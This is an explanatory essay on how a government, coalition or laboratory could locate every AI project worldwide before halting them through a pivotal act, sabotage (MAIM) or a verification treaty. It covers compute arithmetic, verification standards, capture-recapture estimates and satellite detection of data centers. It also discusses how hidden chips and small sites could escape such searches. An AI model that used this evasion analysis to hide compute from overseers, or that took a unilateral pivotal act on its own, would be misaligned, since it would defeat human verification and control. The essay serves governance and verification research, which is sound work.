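# Locating Every Rival AI Project as a Precondition for Stopping Them All

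## Why a plan to stop all other AI projects must first find them

Some researchers think that advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could cause a global catastrophe if its developers failed to control it. Even if one developer is careful, a careless one elsewhere could still cause the catastrophe. Several proposals therefore cover every project. A laboratory or government with a lead might use its own AI to stop all the others at once. States might sabotage one another's projects, or agree to stop together and check that everyone complies.

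All of these proposals assume that somebody knows where the projects are, since both inspectors and saboteurs need a location. Here, an AI project is any organised effort to build advanced AI, whoever is behind it, and the searcher is the government, coalition or laboratory that wants to find every project. Even if the searcher finds nineteen projects out of twenty, the twentieth may still cause the catastrophe.

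### The pivotal act

The most demanding version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the advanced AI described above, will kill everyone. In an early item, he argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI runs, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker groups with less and less of the world's computing power. If the large developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software also stopped worldwide.

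On this view, whoever first controls an AGI must therefore use it to stop the other projects while there are still few of them. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", meaning a single action, taken with the help of advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI afterwards. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not recommend. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take, and he picked it partly because he thinks people are unwilling to discuss any of the real candidates.

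His objection to doing it literally is that the tiny machines that did the burning would have to "hunt down all the GPUs" in a complicated open environment, and he thinks it would be needlessly difficult to make an AI safe for that job. A person can destroy a GPU with a hammer, but reaching every GPU would take superhuman ability. *AGI Ruin* argues that reaching only some would not be enough. If Facebook AI Research and then one of the large corporate laboratories were stopped, an open-source group might still destroy the world a year later. The search would also have to be repeated, because the factories could make more chips the next month.

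Some conceivable plans would avoid the search. An AI that persuaded every developer on Earth to give up would not need to know where their machines were, though persuading them all would hardly be easier than finding the machines. Seizing the chip factories would be more practical. That would stop the supply of new chips, but chips already sold would keep working for years, in places the searcher might not know.

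Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed the search for rival projects in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to disable its competitors and keep control permanently. He looked at six technologies that the rival superpowers had raced to develop, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the leader was between one month and five years ahead of the next to succeed. If AI resembles these technologies, a leader who wants to stop its rivals has about that long to find them.

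Bostrom argued that the difficulty of monitoring depends on its aim. Watching the few projects with the most resources may be enough to keep track of the leader, but preventing all work outside authorised institutions also requires monitoring small groups and individuals, many of whom could make at least some progress. He expected AI projects to be harder to monitor than projects that need a lot of equipment, because AI research required only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper. He thought tracking people was more promising, since most capable researchers with a long-standing interest in the subject have published papers, spoken at conferences or posted on forums, and their contacts lead to others. But a project that was secret from the start could pass for ordinary software development. Only skilled people reading its code could tell the difference, so a government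 could examine only a handful of suspected projects that closely. Bostrom did not rule out a total intelligence failure.

Since Bostrom's 2014 remark about the personal computer, the strongest AI systems have come out of large data centers, which give a searcher physical evidence that he did not count on. That advantage lasts only as long as dangerous AI needs a great deal of hardware, and Yudkowsky expects that to change.

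### Sabotage and agreement

A pivotal act is something one party does to everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, instead describes a standoff between states. They argue that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without intervening: "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). Each side should hold back because it expects sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

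The threat deters only a state that expects to get caught. According to the theory, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the world may be able to put off superintelligence if states can detect and deter each other's attempts to build it. People disagree about whether states can observe each other's progress.

A plan to stop AI projects by agreement rather than by threat still has to start by finding them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China, for example, could check that neither was training an AI above some agreed size. Inspectors would first locate the chips, then set aside the facilities too small to matter, then confirm that the remaining ones were doing something permitted. Any facility missed in the first step would also escape the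 later ones, because inspections cover only declared buildings. Scher and Thiergart also assume that any cheating will come from a state with ample resources, so a declaration that looks honest is weak evidence by itself.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side may audit. The group's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% is residual compute, the capacity that remains unlocated after a search. The plan assumes that China or the United States has hidden that much and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The plan's safety depends on finishing before the hidden project, which the group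 estimates would take more than a decade.

Some of these plans need a more complete search than others. A state that relies on sabotage must find the rivals that are close to succeeding. A treaty can tolerate some leftover compute if there is too little of it to become dangerous in time. Whoever carries out a pivotal act has the hardest task, because the act must work without anyone's cooperation and hold even against groups that are harmless today.

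### What there is to find

An AI project has both bulky parts and parts small enough to fit in a pocket. The bulky parts include the chips, the networks that connect them, and a building with an electricity supply and a cooling system. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. The American company Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and Nvidia's standard server holds eight of them. Fast links join the chips inside a server, at 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 according to Nvidia, and a separate network joins the servers. These connections are necessary because training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results.

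The project also needs researchers to design the system, engineers to keep the machines running, and data, mostly text, code and images. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, which encode everything the model has learned. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Satellites can't detect such a file, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. This is why searchers concentrate on hardware. Scher and Thiergart go further and prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips and a data center is easier to hide than a supply chain.

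Training a model and running it are different activities, though the same chips can do both. Training produces the model's weights. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training at the AI company Anthropic. In pretraining, the model learns to compress text, which amounts to predicting it. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and learns from the results. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing answers from weights that no longer change. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but a popular model produces an enormous number of answers.

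Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic, for example, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The split could be quite different in a data center owned by a bank or a video platform. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use under half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a search limited to them would probably miss most of the hardware.

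Not every dangerous project has to train a model from scratch, either. A group that steals a model's weights, or downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), skips the most expensive step and needs only enough chips to run or modify the model.

### Chips, time and electricity

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the unit is the FLOP, one such operation. How long the run lasts follows from a single formula:

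training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Engineers call this term model FLOPs utilization. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) analysed it in test runs on more than 2,000 H100s. For a large, well-run job, 40% is a reasonable round figure.

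At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations per second. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 25 million seconds.

Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the American AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government later withdrew, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, while the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Neither figure marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to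 a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The very strongest may have taken more, as a commenter points out under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

A project's compute total also depends on what is counted. When the European law was being drafted, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute for later stages of training and for generating artificial training data, and official counts often leave some of that out. Two projects with the same reported total may therefore have used rather different amounts of compute.

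NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* lists the peak power demand of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server. A hundred thousand H100s therefore draw about 130 megawatts at peak. Servers usually run somewhat below their peak, but cooling and other equipment in the building add to the total.

| H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Peak power of the servers |
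|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 290 days | 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 13 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 130 MW |

In each column of times, the number of chips multiplied by the number of days is constant. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days and some 90 gigawatt-hours of electricity, whether its operator uses many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer. A project with fewer chips draws less power at any moment, but its longer run gives a searcher more time to find it.

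Plan A leaves 1.5% of the world's AI compute unlocated, or 15,000 H100e out of every million. By the same formula, if one operator held all 15,000 and could link them well enough to reach 40% utilization, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade only if developing dangerous AI, including the experiments beforehand, takes vastly more computing than one such run. If one such run were enough, finding 98.5% of the chips would gain the searcher only months.

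## What it means to have found every project

A searcher who has found a rival AI project may know that it exists, where it is, or what it is for. To have found every project, the searcher must also know that no others remain. Different plans for stopping AI projects need different combinations of these facts, and evidence that establishes one may not help establish another.

### Four senses of finding

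Detecting a project means having good evidence that it exists somewhere, while locating it means knowing which buildings hold its machines. A chip maker's accounts might show that an unknown company bought 20,000 chips, but not where the chips went. At present, far more AI chips have a known owner than a known address. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centers that Epoch AI identified house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. Epoch AI used public sources and concentrated on large, visible sites, so an intelligence agency could probably do better.

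Identifying a project means knowing what its machines are doing. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centers from other data centers, and may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment may help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe "a large leap" between locating a data center and determining how its operator uses it.

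States have often learned of secret weapons programmes in haphazard ways. Ifft (2014) gives several examples in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, drawing on a career in American arms control. A leak that killed people living nearby exposed the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Inspectors discovered most of Iraq's illegal activities only after the first Gulf War gave them access to the sites.

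No single observation can establish that every project has been found, because that is a claim about the whole world. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on the nuclear material that governments declared. After the discovery of undeclared material at undeclared locations, the agency set out in 1993 to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. It can now conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, but it bases this on a thorough evaluation that found no indications to the contrary. Ifft thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to certify with complete confidence that no hidden nuclear weapons exist anywhere. Even in Iraq, where inspectors had unlimited access, it took a long time to convince people that there were no Scud missiles, which are large.

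A searcher can also have a complete list without knowing that it is complete. That is enough for a single strike, but a government deciding whether to end the search, or whether it can safely restart its own AI development, needs to know that the list is complete.

### Must one locate every rival to stop every rival?

The argument that one must has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A single surviving project is enough to cause the catastrophe.
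2. To stop a project, someone has to act on its machines or its people.
3. Nobody can act on machines or people without knowing where they are.
4. Therefore, whoever wants to prevent the catastrophe must locate every project.

Whether one surviving project is enough to make the stop fail depends on its hardware and how long the stop has to last. A group with fifty chips may be as reckless as any large laboratory, but it poses little danger until algorithms become much more efficient. Yudkowsky expects they will. Someone who expects slower progress, or who needs only a five-year pause, could leave such a group alone.

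Some projects would also stop without anyone shutting them down. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, lists deterrence as one of three purposes of verification. A country that wants to cheat must spend resources on hiding its weapons, which may make it less sure that they are worth having. Similarly, a company might close an AI project because it expects inspectors to find it, even if they never would have. The remaining projects would belong to operators who weighed the risk and went ahead, and they are presumably the ones who have hidden their projects best.

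A few methods can work on hardware whose location is unknown. For example, a manufacturer could build a lock into each chip before selling it. All of these methods miss some hardware, which matters most for plans to disable chips everywhere.

The argument also assumes that a project can be stopped once it is located. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, doubts this. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developers can resume from a copy saved before the attack. The essay's author has taken part in exercises where players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and never saw the sabotage do more than slow a project down.

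The argument is more convincing if it concludes only that the searcher must locate every project that could become dangerous before something else stops it. The number of such projects depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs and how quickly the searcher can correct a mistake.

### The strict standard and the weak one

Under the strict standard, the searcher must find every project. The weak standard allows the searcher to miss some, as long as none of those can become dangerous before the searcher finds it or its hardware wears out.

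Arms controllers have mostly settled for something like the weak standard. According to Woolf, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and wanted to detect violations with no military value as well, because the Soviet Union might gain politically from them. In practice the two policies were much the same. When Paul Nitze defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate in 1988, he promised high confidence, "not perfect confidence", that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed. Allan Krass, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI in 1985, concluded from almost forty years of experience that no other standard can keep a verification system workable.

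The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, currently 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. "Conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. It ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check material more often when its conversion time is shorter.

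The equivalent for hidden AI chips is

time to danger = FLOP needed for a dangerous AI ÷ FLOP the hidden chips perform per year

and a missed project is tolerable if this is longer than either the time the searcher would take to find it or the remaining life of the chips. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous AI takes 10^26 FLOP and that the searcher finds any hidden site within three years. A thousand hidden H100s would need about eight years, so the searcher can afford to miss them. Ten thousand would finish in 290 days.

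The amount of computing needed for a dangerous AI is unknown and probably falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in thirty years as it is now. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any limit on compute can hold indefinitely, and see verification partly as a way to gain time to build defences. They design their system for projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, and accept that it may miss smaller ones. They also point out that a cheat could combine small violations of different kinds into a large one, so they suggest setting the limit for each kind at half the total that would matter.

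*How to Catch a GPU* counts a search as successful if no facility above a chosen size remains unknown. This is a weak standard that uses size to measure danger. As the chosen size falls, more buildings qualify and they look more like ordinary ones, until the search becomes intractable. But if an agreement fully controls the supply of new chips, the searcher has to find hidden facilities only once, when the agreement begins.

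| Plan | Standard it needs | Must it identify what the chips are for? |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act with no monitoring afterwards | Strict, if small groups will eventually be dangerous | Only if it spares other computing |
| Pivotal act followed by permanent monitoring | Weak | Only if it permits other computing |
| Sabotage of the leading rivals | Weak, but the search must be fast | Yes |
| Treaty that permits some uses of large data centers | Weak | Yes |
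| Treaty that bans all large concentrations of AI chips | Weak | No |

Plan A, which tolerates some hidden compute, uses the weak standard. Yudkowsky's version of the pivotal act comes close to needing the strict one.

### The chance of finding them all

Even a very good search will probably fail the strict standard if there are many sites. Suppose 40 sites hold rival projects and a search has a 98% chance of finding each one. It will miss an average of 0.8 sites. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

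To have a 95% chance of finding all 40 sites, the searcher would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/40), or about 0.9987, at each one. That means missing about one site in 780, compared with one in 50 at a 98% success rate. The chance of finding every site falls quickly as the number of sites grows. With 400 sites and a 98% success rate at each, the searcher would find all of them about once in 3,000 attempts.

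Misses are unlikely to be independent, because the searcher uses the same satellites, analysts and assumptions everywhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its methods have a serious blind spot, and that it finds each site with probability 0.809 if they do and 0.999 if they don't. The average is still 98%, so the searcher still misses an average of 0.8 sites. But the chance of finding all 40 rises from 45% to about 86%, because most of the misses now occur in the cases where the methods have the blind spot.

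Correlated misses help the searcher only on the strict standard. When the blind spot exists, the searcher misses seven or eight sites at once. The chance of missing five or more rises from about 0.1% with independent misses to about 9%. Correlation therefore makes the search much less safe on the weak standard, where missing one site may be tolerable but missing eight may not.

Something like this happened after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23s. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of some, and the United States learned for the first time that there were SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). None of the three was a party to the treaty, which may be why the United States had missed all of these missiles.

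### Estimating how many are missing

A searcher can sometimes estimate how many sites it has missed by searching twice with different methods and comparing the lists. Biologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose that satellite imagery finds 200 AI data centers and chip sales records lead to 150, of which 120 are also on the imagery list. Imagery therefore found 80% of the sites in the sales records. If it also found 80% of all sites, there are about 250 in total. The two lists together contain 230, so both methods missed about 20.

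| | In the chip records | Not in the chip records |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery found it | 120 | 80 |
| Imagery missed it | 30 | ? |

Imagery found 120 of the 150 sites in the chip records, or 80%. If the 200 sites it found in all are also 80% of every site, the total is 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250. The two searches together found 230 different sites, so about 20 are missing. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250.

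*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula. The number of sites must stay the same between the searches. Every site must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that chance must not be close to zero. The searches must be independent. The searcher must also recognise every site that appears on both lists. If it recognised only 100 of the 120 shared sites, the formula would give 300 sites instead of 250.

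For AI data centers, the assumption of independence is probably wrong. A small site is harder to see from above and may also leave less evidence in sales records. An operator who hides a project from satellites will probably try to hide its chip purchases too. Sites that escape one search are then more likely to escape the other. The two searches therefore find many of the same sites, which makes both look more thorough than they are and makes the estimate of the total too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) explains how the same problem affects lists of patients. People who test positive for hepatitis A are more likely to go to hospital, so the laboratory's list and the hospital's overlap more than they would if they were independent.

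*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate the size of the error. It measures dependence with an odds ratio, which here compares the odds that imagery finds a site listed in the chip records with the odds that it finds an unlisted one. With the numbers above, the estimate of missing sites is 20 times the odds ratio. If the searches are independent, the ratio is 1 and 20 sites are missing. If the ratio is 5, 100 are missing and the total is 330.

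The two lists don't show which ratio is right, because every value fits the 230 known sites equally well. The searcher needs outside knowledge to narrow the range. If it can argue that the ratio lies between 1 and 5, it can estimate that between 20 and 100 sites are missing, ignoring chance variation in the counts.

A third list allows a weaker assumption than full independence. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate that about 59,000 people died in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024, some 26% above the official count. They still had to make an assumption about how the lists interact that the data could not confirm. Adding more lists does not help count sites that could not have appeared on any of them. If there were 50 such sites in the example, both searches would return the same results and the estimate would still be 250.

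### False alarms

A searcher who wants to miss nothing will flag many innocent sites. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that there were between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, including about 400 between 10 and 100 megawatts and about 140 above 100. These numbers are now dated but adequate for an example. Suppose there are 20,000 data centers, 40 of which hold rival projects, and a test flags 98% of the rival sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That accuracy would be excellent for a test based on images or electricity use.

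The test flags about 39 rival sites and 200 innocent ones, so five out of six alarms are false. It rarely flags any given innocent site, but there are 500 innocent sites for every rival one. If the searcher could ignore sites below 10 megawatts, it would have only 540 to test and would flag about 39 rival sites and 5 innocent ones. This works only as long as no dangerous project can run on less than 10 megawatts.

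Adding a second test of the same quality, independent of the first, forces the searcher to choose between false alarms and missed projects.

| When the searcher flags a site | Rival sites flagged, of 40 | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging all 40 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive (no second test) | 39.2 | 200 | 45% |
| Both tests are positive | 38.4 | 2 | 20% |
| Either test is positive | 39.98 | 397 | 98% |

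Requiring both tests to be positive nearly eliminates false alarms, but the searcher probably misses a project. Requiring only one positive test catches almost every project, but also flags ten innocent sites for every rival project.

Inspectors can tolerate these false alarms, because each one wastes only a visit and some goodwill. A saboteur who acted on the same list would attack nearly 400 data centers belonging to banks, hospitals, film studios and other organizations. Nuclear inspectors have included false alarms in their planning since the 1970s. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an advisory group in 1977 proposed values for four planning goals: the quantity of material, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

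### Disabling every chip

"Burn all GPUs" would avoid the problem of false alarms, because if every AI chip is a target, nobody has to know which ones belong to a dangerous project. The harm would be enormous, since everyone who uses the chips for other work would lose them too. A less drastic option is to prohibit large concentrations of chips, whatever their purpose. MIRI favours setting the limit there or at the chip factories, where states could monitor compliance, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

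The search is harder if every chip is a target. The searcher in the example had to find 40 sites, but now it has to find some 20 million chips, and more if ordinary graphics cards count. Finding 99.9% of them would still leave about 20,000. If those were as fast as H100s, one operator who gathered them all and achieved 40% utilization could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months.

Yudkowsky's imagined machines would still have to do this searching. A computer worm can spread to machines whose location its makers don't know, but MIRI expects a worm attack on AI chips to slow AI development without stopping it. Stuxnet, the best-known worm of this kind, damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, but MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips would be harder to attack, because they come in different designs and belong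 to many organisations. Once the first chips failed, other operators could switch off the power until they had found the cause.

A lock built into the chips is more promising in principle. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that blocks prohibited work, which would stop a project even if no one knew it existed. But the lock has to be in place before the chip is sold and withstand an owner who has a state's resources and years to defeat it. Chips already in use may be too insecure to rely on and, according to Baker and colleagues, may have to be replaced, which would require finding them first.

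## How visible large data centers are

A large AI data center usually takes a year or more to build, draws as much electricity as a city, and releases nearly all of that energy outdoors as heat. Outside analysts can find and measure such sites with satellite images and public records, and they do this well for sites above about 100 megawatts (MW) whose owners make little effort to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and even at the largest ones, outsiders cannot see which chips are in the building or what they are used for.

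### From a news story to an address

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group compiles its public inventory of large AI data centers. Its analysts usually first learn of a site from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

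From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators stand in rows beside the building. A substation is almost always nearby to connect the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey lot full of cables, while in China it often has its own building. A hall of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst.

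Most of this equipment is recognisable in images with 50-centimetre pixels, though the small fans on some cooling units are recognisable only at 30 centimetres or better. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, but their pixels are ten metres wide, so they show little more than cleared land and large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one set of images covering all of China would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but a research group has to know roughly where to look before buying images.

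### Measuring power by the cooling equipment

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment, which is hard to miss, gives a good idea of how much power the site can use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a modern cabinet of 72 AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data center cabinet. Air can't carry that much heat away efficiently, so liquid carries it from the chips to large machines outside.

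To estimate the capacity of those machines, Epoch AI compared the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products with features that a satellite can see, such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment alone can draw. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power for the whole facility is about 20% higher than IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 40% higher elsewhere.

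Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. From these figures, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the same building implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

Equipment specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be double or half what Epoch AI's model predicts. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates Epoch had for comparison, but Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW has about an 80% chance of being between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated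 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

### Permits, suppliers and heat

Air quality permits provide another check. Data centers normally need one because their diesel generators pollute, and it lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, though less often at the largest data centers. Many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't put permits online.

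Suppliers also leave records, so a searcher could start from an order for gas turbines and look for the customer. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists the turbines for two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. One rental company, Solaris, has committed about 1,140 MW of turbines to them, two-thirds of its order book. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six sources on power, including permits, company statements and its own models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

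Infrared cameras record heat directly, which could show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses infrared images from drones. Satellite infrared imaging is mostly untried for this purpose, at least in public. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing it with HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 whose infrared images have a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The federation expects the walls and roofs of data halls, their chillers and their substations to be visible at that resolution.

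For now, analysts look for smaller clues in ordinary images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia, northern China. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. The analysts saw these smears on Building 1 in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from Building 1 but not from Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so they counted only Building 1 as fully running. By May, the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked in front.

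### Colossus 2

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is an example of these methods used together. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, builders began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. By September, images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. SpaceX, the parent company, later reported in a securities filing that its first group of chips there used about 210 MW.

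By June 2026, the stages described in the filing added up to about 830 MW for the AI servers. Epoch AI added 14% for other computing equipment, which gave 946 MW of IT power. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW, and the turbines about 900 MW. Both estimates from physical equipment were within about 10% of the estimate from the company's own figures.

In September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center in the world, at an estimated 946 MW. By early November, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which puts it first again, with the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

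### How much of the world's capacity is on the list

Public coverage of large data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the inventory with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That estimate is well above the 15% in *How to Catch a GPU*, but the interval implies that between about 21% and 70% of the world's capacity is probably missing from the list.

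Some of the missing sites would be easy to find. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and those that will never reach about 100 MW, although it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. Even with the cooperation that Plan A assumes, the United States and China would need a far more complete list than Epoch AI's to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

The list is weakest on China, the country that matters most to American searchers. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* named at least four Chinese sites by early November. China doesn't hide all of its large data centers. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) includes a drone photograph of one in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia,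 and describes how fast the region's computing capacity is growing.

### Checking what companies say

The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images add to company announcements at two sites. The first was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, which was consistent with an image from the day before. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. However, an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

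Images from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards in Ajman, but nothing in them identified the site as a future data center. Someone who knows about the data center can trace it back to these yards, but a searcher without that knowledge would have to pick them out from all the other fenced construction yards.

The second site was Colossus 1, the same company's older data center in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the larger one, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which matched what the utility said it would supply. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW compared with a published 300 MW. Aerial photographs also showed that the site had 35 gas turbines by April 2025, which broke the rules because the permits on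 offer covered only 15. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The study covers only two sites, so it can't provide an error rate. Its author concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. The Madison County search doesn't contradict this, since its analysts already knew the county and the company. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. In response, the study's author agrees about the chips but thinks that rough estimates of a site's capacity are possible.

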